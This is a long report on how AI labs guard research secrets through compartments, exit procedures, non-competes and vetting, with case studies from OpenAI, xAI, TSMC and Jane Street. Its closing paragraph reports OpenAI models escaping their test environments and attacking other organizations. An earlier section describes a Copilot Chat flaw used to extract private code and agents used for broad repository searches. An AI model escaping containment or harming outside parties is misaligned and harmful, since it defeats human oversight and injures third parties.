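A lab that restricted access to every idea would get very little done, so it has to choose the ideas whose loss would hurt it most. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that choice to the lab but describe traits that can guide it. An idea that leaks easily is a more attractive target if it works on many kinds of models and will stay useful for a long time.

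Outsiders can also work out some ideas from a finished product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say outsiders easily notice the concept of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A subtle training trick, however, may leave no visible sign. A lab therefore gains little by restricting the concept after launch but may be able to keep the trick secret for much longer.

How long an idea will stay valuable is hard to judge. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, according to research that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. At that pace, a secret method that halves the computing power needed gives a lab a lead of about eight months, or less if progress has since sped up. If the lab takes three months to set up a compartment for the method, much of that lead will be gone.

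The next step is to group the ideas. A boundary between groups is easiest to maintain when few people need to cross it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest several boundaries, including one between current capabilities and plans for future research. This one is probably easy to maintain, since most researchers can do their current work without knowing those plans. They also suggest separating new model designs from methods for processing training data, which would be harder because a change to one often affects the other. Their third suggestion is to separate general methods from those specific to dangerous capabilities, so that a lab could strictly guard the dangerous ones even if it left most of its research open to all staff.

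Each compartment needs an owner who decides who has access. The access list should name individuals rather than departments, and record who approved each person and why. The owner should be willing to refuse requests. Someone who needs only one answer should usually get that answer without being added to the list.

### Applying the list everywhere

A list of who may know an idea does little good if people who aren't on it can read the same idea in a chat channel. The table suggests how a lab could apply such a list in five places.

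| Where the idea is | How to apply the list | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Code storage | Give the compartment its own repository | An engineer copies secret code into a shared component |
| Documents | Label the files and store them where only listed people can open them | Someone pastes a paragraph into an unlabeled file |
| Chat | Use a closed channel that only listed people can join | A colleague answers a question in a larger channel |
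| Meeting rooms | Meet in an area that only listed people can enter | Somebody hides a recorder or forgets to wipe the whiteboard |
| Internal AI tools | Let the tool search only what the person asking may read | The tool runs under an account that can read everything |

Many companies keep the code for different projects in one shared repository, or monorepo, which makes it easier to change several projects at once. Plumb (2026) explains in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that on GitHub, a widely used service for storing code, permission to read covers a whole repository. A company can require extra approval for changes to a particular folder, but it can't hide that folder from people who can read the rest, so secret training code needs a separate repository.

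The five places should also share one list of the compartment's members. At level 3 for insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose that changes to a compartment's membership take effect automatically in every connected system. With five separate lists, a researcher who moved to another project might lose access to the old project's code in March and still be reading its chat in June.

### From informal sharing to separate buildings

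Brass-Gershovich and colleagues show how compartments tighten from one level to the next by following a single request through an invented company, FrontierOrg. Its training team has a recipe that saves a lot of computing power. Dr. Chen, who works on training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data. If the company has no restrictions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr. Chen downloads it to her laptop.

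**Level 2** relies on managers to share sensitive research only with people who need it. Dr. Chen can't open the training team's files, so she asks her manager, who gets a summary from the head of the training team. This takes few resources, but it depends on judgment, and a team leader in a hurry could send the whole recipe. RAND's overview of level 2 includes written authorization lists, but its detailed requirements introduce them only at level 3. A lab might as well start the lists at level 2, because they need few resources and the lab will need them later.

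**Level 3** makes the compartments formal. Each has a codeword that doesn't hint at its contents, and members sign a confidentiality agreement specific to that compartment. A member of the training compartment writes Dr. Chen a summary that leaves out the techniques and settings, and sends it through a channel that logs the transfer. Monitoring software raises an alert because the training compartment and Dr. Chen's have never exchanged anything before.

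At this level, researchers can't use personal devices or USB drives for the work, they have to lock up their notes when they leave their desks, and security staff check on them at random. Labels on files also block some ordinary actions, such as saving a copy to an unapproved folder.

**Level 4** gives each compartment its own encryption keys. An intruder who controlled every server in Dr. Chen's compartment still couldn't read the training team's files. Two members of the training compartment must approve her request, and her copy of the summary carries a unique marker so investigators can trace a leak. The operating system also restricts the export of any document she writes from the summary. If she combines summaries from several compartments, her work could become very hard to share.

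Staff work under much tighter restrictions than at level 3. Secure buildings have no Wi-Fi, personal phones stay outside the most sensitive areas, and staff can work remotely only from approved fixed locations. They need approval for some foreign travel and must tell the company about relationships that could expose them to pressure. They also can't use cloud coding assistants that send data to another company.

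Another level 4 measure is the canary trap, in which the lab circulates slightly altered versions of a secret so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source. RAND suggests altering training recipes or settings, among other things. This seems risky in a research lab, because somebody might train a model with the altered setting and waste weeks of computing time.

At **Level 5**, the two teams work in separate secure facilities. Dr. Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through an administrative office whose staff may handle requests but not technical content. Two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people carry it on a removable drive to a handover point. Staff may have to live on or near the site. Only people cleared by a single country can access certain ideas, which could exclude many of a lab's foreign researchers. The buildings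 can take years to plan and build, and the lab may need government help.

Dr. Chen gets much the same summary at levels 2 to 5. The stricter levels mainly make it harder for a thief to get the rest of the recipe. A lab that hasn't yet taught its managers to send summaries would therefore gain a lot from level 2 before spending anything on separate encryption keys. But the scenario is invented, so it can't show how often real researchers would ignore the rules to meet a deadline.

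### What OpenAI and Meta do

OpenAI seems to have combined open and closed arrangements. It stored most of its code in a single repository, according to five people familiar with its practices cited in a Reuters report on AsiaOne. In the past it also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the shared repository doesn't hold all of its code, the critical details of its models or the model weights. The company and one of the five people also said that OpenAI has restricted access to sensitive work.

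Both accounts could be true, because a company can keep its most sensitive work separate and still leave valuable methods where everyone who writes code can read them. OpenAI's reply covers "much" of that work, and outsiders can't check how much remains in the shared repository.

For some projects, OpenAI has been far stricter. It developed o1, a reasoning model, in 2024 under a system it calls tenting, in which only people formally admitted to a project can see its code and data. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that the system restricts even conversations between teams. Only people cleared for o1 could discuss it in shared office space, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*.

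OpenAI's system for limiting access slowed collaboration. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. The same person said OpenAI later began giving people access to only the parts they needed. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that the system separated even senior staff from one another. SiliconANGLE and Maginative rely on the Financial Times report, which used unnamed sources, so the complaints may come from only a few people.

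All-or-nothing access to a project can also weaken security. If a researcher needs one result from the project, the manager must either refuse or reveal the entire project. After a few dozen such requests, many people may know far more than their work requires. The summaries in RAND's scenario avoid this problem, but they take time to write.

OpenAI also divides its offices. It has "tented spaces" behind turnstiles, and its private and public meeting rooms are in separate areas with different access rules, according to Constantin. Meta has put its Superintelligence Lab in a building in Menlo Park that other staff can't enter. Even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

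Other labs could easily copy the rule for senior vice-presidents, and it would help with executives who assume their rank entitles them to see everything. The building keeps other employees away from screens, whiteboards and conversations, but it doesn't limit what the people inside can read. It also protects the code only if the lab blocks access over the company network.

### Why AI agents make shared code more dangerous

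OpenAI's shared repository was so large, dense and complicated that it may once have put off some thieves, according to AsiaOne. AI agents have removed much of that protection. In an invented example, a skilled engineer who reads 1,000 lines of code an hour would need 20,000 hours, or about ten working years, to read a repository of 20 million lines. A hundred agents that each read 100,000 lines an hour would finish in two hours.

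An agent can also find things that the thief doesn't know how to look for. A keyword search works only if the thief knows a project's name or some of its vocabulary, but an agent can act on a general request, such as "find the recent changes that saved the most computing time," and explain those changes to someone who has never worked on them.

Outsiders who take over an employee's account gain that employee's access. In July 2026, researchers at the security startup Hacktron started from a flaw in OpenAI's community forum and used one employee's account to reach the company's internal monorepo in less than 72 hours. Plumb reports that the researchers proposed a single harmless change and stopped without reading the source code. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after they first reported the problem. The account's permissions would have determined how much a thief could read.

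Erik Avakian, a former chief information security officer for Pennsylvania, told Plumb that companies should start by checking what an agent's credential, such as an employee's login or a digital key, lets the agent read and change, and which other systems it can reach. He recommends giving each agent its own identity, with narrow permissions that expire quickly. An agent using a senior engineer's login can read everything the engineer can, even if its task involves only one small program.

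Internal AI tools need similar limits. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer charged over the recorder at OpenAI, allegedly used one to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Someone could use a tool with wide enough access to find research just as easily.

A tool that searches documents can check the user's permissions before it opens each one. That check doesn't help if the lab has trained the tool's model on secret code, because the model may reproduce some of that code for anyone. At level 2, RAND would therefore let a lab train on its sensitive research only after a review, and use the resulting model only within the same security boundary.

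A tool can leak data even if it respects permissions. In 2025, researchers demonstrated a flaw in GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot Chat, that let attackers extract code from private repositories their victims could read. A lab should therefore also limit where an assistant can send what it finds.

### Five projects and ten integrators

At the example lab, where every figure is invented, all 500 researchers can at first read everything. The lab then splits them into five projects of 100. Two people from each project become integrators, who can read all five projects and combine their results. This cuts the number of researchers who can read everything from 500 to ten.

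The expected loss in the table is the average number of projects stolen, again assuming that each person has a 1-in-1,000 chance of trying to steal in any year and that a thief takes everything they can access. In the alternative in the last column, each integrator reads only two projects. Five projects form ten pairs, so ten integrators can each cover a different pair.

| | Everyone reads everything | Ten integrators read all five projects | Ten integrators read two projects each |
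|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who can read all five | 500 | 10 | 0 |
| Yearly chance that at least one of them tries to steal | 39% | 1% | 0% |
| Expected loss per year, in projects | 2.5 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Fewest people a thief would need for all five | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The chance that some researcher tries to steal something is 39 percent in all three cases, but compartments reduce the expected loss by almost four-fifths because most thieves can take only one project.

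Limiting what researchers know about other projects also prevents some useful conversations. The lab's 500 researchers form 124,750 possible pairs, and in 100,000 of those pairs the two people now work on different projects. Most of these pairs would never have discussed their work anyway, but nobody can predict which ones would have had a useful conversation. The data team might spend a month testing a filter that the training team tried and dropped last year. Summaries are unlikely to prevent this, because people rarely ask another team about an experiment they don't know happened.

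If each of the other 490 researchers needed something from another project twice a month, and each summary took half an hour, the integrators would spend 490 hours a month on summaries. That is 49 hours each, or nearly a third of a full-time job. The researchers who received the summaries couldn't check them against the original work, so a misunderstanding could end up in an expensive training run. A patient insider could also piece together much of a recipe by asking a series of narrow questions. The lab should therefore review each person's requests as a whole, as well as one by one.

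The integrators are now the main risk. The 1 percent figure holds only if they are no more likely to steal than anyone else, but a foreign intelligence service would much rather recruit an integrator than an ordinary researcher. It could probably identify them, since people from every project bring them questions. If recruiters raised each integrator's annual chance of trying to steal to 1 in 50, the chance that at least one of the ten would try in a given year would be about 18 percent. Integrators would then account for two-thirds of the expected loss, although they are only 2 percent of the researchers. If each integrator's chance rose to about 1 in 25, the expected loss would be as high as it was before the lab had compartments.

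The lab may also have more integrators than it realizes. If 15 administrators of its code and document systems can open any file, 25 people can read everything, and the chance that one of them makes an attempt rises from 1 percent to 2.5 percent, even at the original odds per person. Separate encryption keys, as at level 4, can keep administrators from reading the files they manage.

Ten integrators are few enough for the lab to protect well. If a thorough background investigation cost $5,000, an invented figure, investigating all ten would cost $50,000. The lab could also log everything they read and brief them individually about recruiters. But these measures wouldn't bring the lab to level 4, at which no single insider should be able to get a complete set of insights. Under level 5's one-compartment rule, the lab couldn't use integrators for its most sensitive research.

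Giving each integrator access to only two projects would meet the level 4 condition, but nobody could see how all five fit together. The lab's software could still combine them. RAND describes systems that assemble sensitive components only when a job runs and then remove or restrict the assembled version, so a training run could use code from five projects without any researcher reading all of it. If the run failed because of an interaction among three projects, no integrator could trace the fault alone. The lab could then open all five projects to two integrators for a few days, log what they read, and remove the extra access once they found the cause.

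## Managing employees who leave for competitors

Compartments limit what a researcher learns, but many researchers join rivals and take what they learned with them. A lab can demand its files back, but it has much less control over what a former employee remembers.

### Files, secrets and skill

An engineer who uploads a lab's training code to a personal account has taken the lab's property, but a researcher who has become good at working out why training runs fail can use that general skill anywhere. The difficult cases are those in which someone takes no files but remembers a specific secret. Many US courts protect a memorized trade secret as they would a copied one, though the owner will find it harder to prove that anyone used it.

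| What the person takes | Who has the right to use it | What the lab can do |
|---|---|---|
| Copied code or documents | The lab | Check its logs, demand the files back, sue |
| The exact settings of a secret training recipe, from memory | The lab, if it can show that they are a trade secret | Remind the person before they leave, sue if it finds evidence of use |
| Knowledge that an approach failed | Often disputed | Identify the most valuable failures, but expect the person to avoid repeating them |
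| Skill at diagnosing failed training runs | The person | Pay them enough to stay |

### An exit procedure

A lab could follow these six steps, beginning on the day someone gives notice.

1. Review what the person has accessed over the past few months. Reviewers should look for large downloads, uploads to personal accounts, printing, and broad searches by AI agents working for the person. They should start that day, because people tend to copy files shortly before resigning.
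2. Reduce the person's access. The lab should immediately end their access to model weights and to any compartment they don't need for handing over their work. It should also stop their agents and change any shared passwords.
3. Recover laptops, badges and security keys, and keep a copy of each laptop's drive for several months. A lab that wipes the laptop for the next employee may destroy its only evidence.
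4. Hold an interview that names the secrets still protected. "Everything you worked on" is too vague to guide anyone. The lab can go through the entries in its trade-secret register that list the person as a contributor, and answer questions about what they may discuss.
5. Ask where the person is going and whether they have any of the lab's files at home, and have them sign a statement that they have returned everything. The statement should make clear that they may still report suspected crimes to the authorities.
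6. Write to the new employer if the person's next job is close to their old one. The letter should state the person's obligations without accusing them of anything or describing the secrets.

If each departure took ten hours of staff time (an invented figure) and 75 of the example lab's researchers left every year, the procedure would take 750 hours a year, less than half of one full-time job.

### Xuechen Li's exit from xAI

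xAI, the developer of the Grok models, had much of this procedure on paper when Xuechen Li left in the summer of 2025. Li was one of its first 20 or so engineers and worked on every part of its technology. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), he copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal account on July 25, after renaming and compressing them, and deleted his system logs. He resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI. On August 1, his last day, he signed a certificate stating that he had returned all of xAI's documents.

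xAI found the upload on August 11, during a routine review of logs from its security software. If it had reviewed Li's activity when he resigned, it might have found a three-day-old upload while he was still an employee. xAI says it relied on the certificate and let him leave without investigating further. But a thief can sign such a certificate as easily as an honest person. It gives the lab an additional legal claim, but can't replace a check of the logs.

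Recovering the files was difficult. xAI says Li admitted the copying in writing and in meetings attended by his lawyer, and agreed to let the company's experts search his devices and accounts. He supplied passwords, but not the one for the most important account. He had changed it the day xAI demanded its files back, and his lawyer said Li couldn't remember the new one.

xAI sued Li on August 28. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), Judge Rita Lin told him to surrender his devices and accounts for examination. She also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its information. Li's lawyer was concerned that parts of the order could force him to incriminate himself, as Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces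 Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported. OpenAI withdrew its job offer, and Li never started work there.

### xAI's claims against OpenAI

In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired away xAI staff and encouraged them to bring secrets. OpenAI (2025) called xAI's theories "meritless." Judge Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI revise it, according to Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026). xAI had described eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but had not described any misconduct by OpenAI itself.

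Lin rejected the revised version of xAI's suit on June 15, this time without allowing another attempt. xAI had pointed to OpenAI's questions about Li's past projects. Lin considered the questions routine in hiring and wrote that a ruling for xAI could make employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work," according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

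xAI's success against Li had also weakened its case against OpenAI. Because the order kept him from starting work, xAI had no basis for arguing that OpenAI had used anything he took. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a series of articles by a Boston law firm, makes this point and describes a further problem that xAI would have faced at trial. Nobody can easily tell from outside whether a stolen method helped to train a particular model.

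Courts accept indirect evidence. In a 2019 case, a competitor of the self-driving car company WeRide demonstrated advanced driving abilities ten weeks after a senior employee left WeRide. An expert testified that nobody could have developed those abilities independently in that time, and the judge temporarily restricted the competitor. This argument would be harder to make about AI models, because labs release better ones so often that a sudden improvement looks normal.

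A lab that hires from rivals can protect itself fairly cheaply by telling recruits in writing not to bring any files and by having interviewers ask about candidates' skills but not about unpublished details.

### Garden leave at trading firms

Quantitative trading firms, which use mathematical models to decide what to buy and sell, have a similar problem. Their strategies are often simple enough for employees to remember, and they lose value as competitors discover them. Many firms therefore use garden leave, a paid period after resignation during which the person may not work for a competitor. Some use non-compete clauses, which forbid competing work after the job ends, with or without pay. Together, these restrictions commonly last between six months and a year for traders and researchers, and up to two years for some senior people. Firms often pay only the base salary during this time,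 although a trader may earn far more from bonuses.

Jane Street, a large New York trading firm, was unusual in not relying on non-competes. In early 2024 two of its traders, Douglas Schadewald and Daniel Spottiswood, left for Millennium Management, a hedge fund. Jane Street sued them and Millennium that April, alleging that the traders had taken a secret strategy that had earned it about $1 billion the year before. Jane Street said its profits from the strategy had fallen sharply since they left. The traders replied that they were using their own skill and experience. The parties settled in December 2024 without disclosing the terms, so no court decided how much of the strategy was a trade secret and how much was the traders' own skill.

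The suit also drew attention to the secret. During a hearing, a lawyer revealed that the strategy involved options in India. India's securities regulator later said that press reports about the case had prompted it to examine Jane Street's trading there. In July 2025 it temporarily barred the firm from the Indian market and accused it of manipulating prices, which Jane Street denies. Garden leave would have delayed the two traders without a public hearing. A lab that sues over a training method can expect its rivals to read every filing.

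### Two executives who left TSMC

Liang Mong-song, a senior research executive at TSMC, left in February 2009 with a two-year non-compete. He taught at universities, first in Taiwan and then in South Korea, and joined Samsung in July 2011, a few months after the non-compete expired. TSMC sued that year, alleging that he had given TSMC's secrets to Samsung. In 2014 an appeals court in Taiwan barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in August 2015.

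That was a legal victory for TSMC, but the final ruling came only about four months before the ban ended. Samsung had already begun mass-producing chips with its 14-nanometer process early in 2015, before TSMC's competing process was in volume production. In 2017 Liang became co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.

Wei-Jen Lo, a TSMC senior vice president who had helped bring its 2-nanometer process to mass production, retired in July 2025. Five days earlier, TSMC's general counsel had held an exit interview with him, reminded him in writing of his duties and explained his non-compete. According to TSMC's statement, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC sues former executive over defection to Intel*, he said he would join an academic institution. He then became an executive vice president at Intel, where he had worked for 18 years before joining TSMC.

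TSMC sued Lo on November 25, 2025, relying on his non-compete (Bloomberg Law, *TSMC Sues Ex-Executive Over Move to Join Intel*, 2025). The company also alleges that he accessed information about its 2-nanometer and next-generation A14 processes before retiring (TechNode, *TSMC ex-executive accused of leaking trade secrets after joining Intel*, 2025). Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told employees that Intel saw no merit in the allegations. The Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS reported that TSMC hadn't disclosed how long the non-compete lasts.

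Taiwanese prosecutors opened their own investigation. They had Lo's homes searched for computers and USB drives and asked to seize his stock and real estate. The investigation was still open in July 2026, according to *Taiwan Erases TSMC Executive From ITRI Website After He Joined Intel* (Zafar, 2026). Lo had retired about a year earlier.

TSMC's exit interview with Lo followed good practice, but it couldn't make him disclose his plans. It gave TSMC a dated record that he knew about the non-compete, which may help in court. A lab can ask departing employees to report a change of plans, but it should decide what to review based on their past access, since what they say about their next job may be wrong.

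### Non-competes at Google DeepMind and the ban in California

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, has its headquarters in London, where courts will enforce a non-compete if it is no broader than the employer reasonably needs. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that some of DeepMind's British staff had six-month non-competes and some senior researchers had year-long ones. Google kept paying them during those periods. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote publicly that staff were contacting him in despair about how to escape their non-competes. Google said it used non-competes selectively.

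British rules on non-compete clauses may change. In November 2025 the government asked for comments on several possible reforms, including limiting how long the clauses can last and banning them completely. An earlier government proposed a three-month limit in 2023 but never put it into law.

California voids nearly all non-competes, with exceptions mainly for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. Since 2024 this has applied even to agreements signed outside the state, although a British court might still enforce one. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-competes nationwide, but a Texas judge struck down the rule in August 2024 and the agency dropped its appeal a year later. The rules still vary by state, and Florida now lets employers hold some highly paid staff to garden leave or non-competes of up to four years.

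In some other states, a company can argue that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets because their new job is so similar to the old one. California courts reject this argument because accepting it would turn a confidentiality agreement into a non-compete. Beck Reed Riden explain that under California law, neither possessing a secret nor being likely to use it later is misappropriation on its own.

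A California lab still has some options. The order against Li kept him out of competing AI work for a time because xAI had evidence that he had taken files. A lab can also forbid current employees from doing competing work, so it could offer people who resign six more months of employment at full pay with no duties. But employees could refuse and join a rival right away, and a penalty for refusing would probably be void. Those in a hurry to use what they know would turn the offer down, leaving mostly people with no immediate plans to accept it.

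### What six months of leave would cost

Suppose that 15 percent of the example lab's 500 researchers leave each year and that each earns $1 million a year, both invented figures. Paying those 75 people for six months in which they do no research for the lab would cost 75 × $500,000 = $37.5 million, or 7.5 percent of what the lab pays its researchers each year.

The benefit of leave depends on how fast secrets lose value. Suppose each person who leaves knows one method worth an eight-month lead, in line with the pace of progress that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. Suppose also that these methods are anywhere from brand new to eight months old, and that everyone would reveal theirs on the first day of a new job. The lab would lose an average of four months of lead per method. The table shows how much of that loss would be prevented by leave.

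| Length of leave | Cost per year | Share of the lost lead it would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $18.75 million | 61% |
| 6 months | $37.5 million | 94% |
| 12 months | $75 million | 100% |

A full year of leave is hard to justify for most training methods. The second six months would double the cost and prevent almost no additional loss. If progress were twice as fast, so that a method gave a lead of only four months, three months of leave would prevent 94 percent of the loss.

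These percentages are upper limits, because most people who change jobs don't reveal their former employer's secrets, and a rival may learn the same method from a paper or another recruit while the lab is still paying for the leave. If only three of the 75 would have revealed something important, the lab would spend $12.5 million to delay each leak. Leave also does nothing about files that someone copied before resigning, as Li allegedly did.

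The lab could save most of the money by offering paid leave only to people who know its newest and most valuable methods. If there were 60 of them and they left at the same rate, nine would go each year, and six months' pay for them would cost $4.5 million. The lab's compartment lists would show who they were. The lab could also move someone who is thinking of leaving to less sensitive work for a few months, so that their knowledge would go out of date while they were still doing something useful.

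### Free movement and innovation

Restricting departures may also slow research across the industry. Ronald Gilson, a law professor, argued in 1999 that California's refusal to enforce non-competes helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston. Engineers could take what they had learned to a competitor or start their own company, so ideas spread quickly. AI has followed the same pattern. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and a strict non-compete could have delayed them for a year or more.

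Silicon Valley had other advantages, so its success is weak evidence about non-competes. Changes in state law are a better test. Michigan made non-competes enforceable in 1985, apparently by accident, when it replaced an old antitrust law. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) compared Michigan inventors with those in states that still didn't enforce non-competes. After the change, the rate at which Michigan inventors moved between employers fell by about 8 percent relative to the others.

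Less movement of employees between companies appears to reduce invention. In *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023) studied many changes in noncompete law and found that a typical increase in enforceability led to 16 to 19 percent fewer patents over the next ten years, when patents were weighted by how often later inventors cited them.

Some evidence supports non-competes. A company may invest more if it expects its staff to stay. *The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship* (Jessica Jeffers, 2024) found that established companies that depended on skilled staff did invest more when non-competes became easier to enforce. It also found that fewer people started new companies.

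Patents are an imperfect guide to AI research because labs keep many of their best methods secret instead of patenting them. These studies also count the spread of an idea as a benefit. But a six-month delay could be worthwhile for a method that makes dangerous capabilities easier to build, even if the delay slowed research.

A lab setting its own policy will care more about its own staff than about innovation in general. Strict terms may drive away recruits who have offers from rivals without such terms. And if every lab imposed six months of leave, the example lab would wait six months for each researcher it hired from a competitor.

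## Why bank and defense controls fit AI research cultures poorly

Researchers who dislike a lab's exit terms, phone bans, background investigations or closed projects can take a job at another lab, so controls that work on bank tellers could drive away the people a lab most needs. Five features of AI research make this more likely: researchers work by open discussion, they expect to publish and change jobs, many are foreign nationals, their duties change quickly, and their employers are racing one another. The evidence is much better for some of these features than for others.

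### Open discussion and the freedom to publish

During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), economist Daniel Gross found that fewer later inventions built on the secret ones, and that companies that received the orders moved their patenting into other fields until at least 1960.

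Gross measured the effect of hiding inventions from outsiders, which AI labs already do with many of their methods. The Economist describes America's leading AI talent as increasingly concentrated in secretive labs, and those labs still improve their models quickly. It is less clear how much a lab loses when its own researchers can't talk to one another. According to City AM, OpenAI's closed projects slowed collaboration and frustrated some teams. OpenAI still finished its o1 model under those rules. A lab could get a better answer by counting how often two teams run the same failed experiment before and after it separates them.

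Researchers also lose something they value when they can't publish. For *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern surveyed postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers. He compared offers made to the same person to rule out differences in ability. Employers that let scientists publish their own research offered roughly a fifth to a quarter less pay, which suggests that scientists will accept less money to be able to publish.

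If the example lab's 500 researchers, at a hypothetical salary of $1 million each, wanted 20 percent more to give up publication, the lab would pay an extra $100 million a year. That is more than it would cost to give everyone who resigned a full year of garden leave. But biologists of the 1990s may be a poor guide, because AI researchers already earn far more than most professors.

Banks and chipmakers also employ people with scarce skills. Trading firms recruit from the same mathematics and computer science departments as AI labs, forbid their staff to publish strategies, and put them on garden leave when they resign. They still fill their jobs, mostly by paying well. A lab can also pay well, and it can let researchers publish later. If each entry in the lab's trade-secret register has a review date, researchers know when to ask for permission to publish.

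### Foreign researchers and security clearances

The Economist traced the education of almost 4,000 researchers with papers at the December 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, the largest AI conference. Among those at American institutions, about 35 percent had a first degree from China, and the same share had one from the United States. The Economist also looked at 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5, including designers and marketing staff, and found that 15 percent had at least one Chinese degree. The conference figure may overstate the share of Chinese-educated researchers at the leading labs, which publish less.

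*Voices of Innovation*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, found that 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. About three-quarters of them held university positions when they published their work. According to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), nearly half of those completing AI-related doctorates were not US citizens.

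Where someone studied is only a rough guide to their citizenship. A researcher with a degree from Beijing may since have become a US citizen, and naturalized citizens can get clearances. So nobody can calculate from these figures how many lab researchers are ineligible, but a lab that required clearances for all its research would probably lose a large share of its staff.

In June 2026 a rule based on nationality cut Anthropic's foreign employees off from two of the company's own models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Commerce Department had told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to them, "whether inside or outside the United States," as quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026). Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. The department lifted the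 controls on June 30, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026).

The best reply to this objection is that defense contractors and chipmakers have employed foreign nationals for decades. US export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export to that person's country. Companies handle this with a technology control plan, a written procedure for who may see what. A Just Security article proposes that labs adapt these plans and match the vetting to a person's access. For most staff, labs would check only their immigration status and whether they appear on government watch lists. People who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would answer questions about regular travel, business ties and contact with foreign governments. The few who could move raw model weights would get the closest scrutiny.

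No license exception for partner countries covers Chinese nationals, so some of them would need individual licenses and would have to stay off the controlled work while they waited. The government's policy is to refuse them licenses for weapons-related technical data. A lab would therefore have to keep its Chinese researchers out of certain weapons tests, but it could let them do nearly everything else.

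California law is another obstacle. If an outside firm investigates an employee's character and associations, the employer must disclose the inquiry, get written permission and offer the person a copy of the report. A counterintelligence specialist who testified to the Senate said companies sometimes skip foreign-influence checks because they don't want the subject to read the report. Just Security suggests that the government do the sensitive part of the vetting and give the lab only a recommendation. That would protect the lab's secrets but leave a rejected researcher unable to see or correct a mistake.

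Turning people away also creates security risks. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a scientist who loses a federal grant over security concerns still has the idea and has a reason to seek money elsewhere. A lab that pushes out a researcher has the same problem. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, calls nationality-based exclusion "strategic self-harm" and recommends openness by default, with safeguards for clearly defined sensitive areas.

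So far, most Chinese AI researchers who reached the United States have stayed. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019 and had papers at that year's NeurIPS. By 2025, 87 were still at US institutions and ten worked for Chinese ones. Even a few departures can matter. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the best with downloadable weights.

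### Changing duties and the race to launch

Bank controls rely on stable job descriptions, which let the bank list the jobs that conflict. Researchers at an AI lab, however, may work on training data in spring and evaluation in summer. OpenAI reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers onto security work in August 2026. With fixed roles, it would have had to rewrite all of their permissions at once.

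If each of the example lab's researchers changed projects three times a year (an invented rate), there would be 1,500 changes a year, or about six every working day. If a manager has to remember to remove the old permissions each time, people will steadily accumulate access.

This objection applies more to fixed roles than to access control in general. A lab can grant access for a project and have it expire unless somebody renews it, as Anthropic and OpenAI say they do for weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include temporary privileged access at level 3 for research insights. Temporary access is more useful when duties change quickly, because nobody has to predict what a researcher will need next year.

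The evidence that competition works against security is stronger, at least at OpenAI. AsiaOne cited five people familiar with the company who described years of staff warnings. Some employees argued that its controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive technical information fairly easily. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security." The five are unnamed and may have been especially unhappy with the company, but DePue made much the same complaint under his own name.

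OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, replied that the company is one of the most targeted organizations in the world and that its recent actions showed its security program was working. On November 2, 2026, the day before the Reuters report, OpenAI announced a security sprint with outside researchers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). The sprint and the August reassignment suggest that management can change its priorities, but they don't explain why the change took years.

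Two employees also warned top executives by email that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Straits Times. Months later, OpenAI models escaped their test environments and attacked other organizations.

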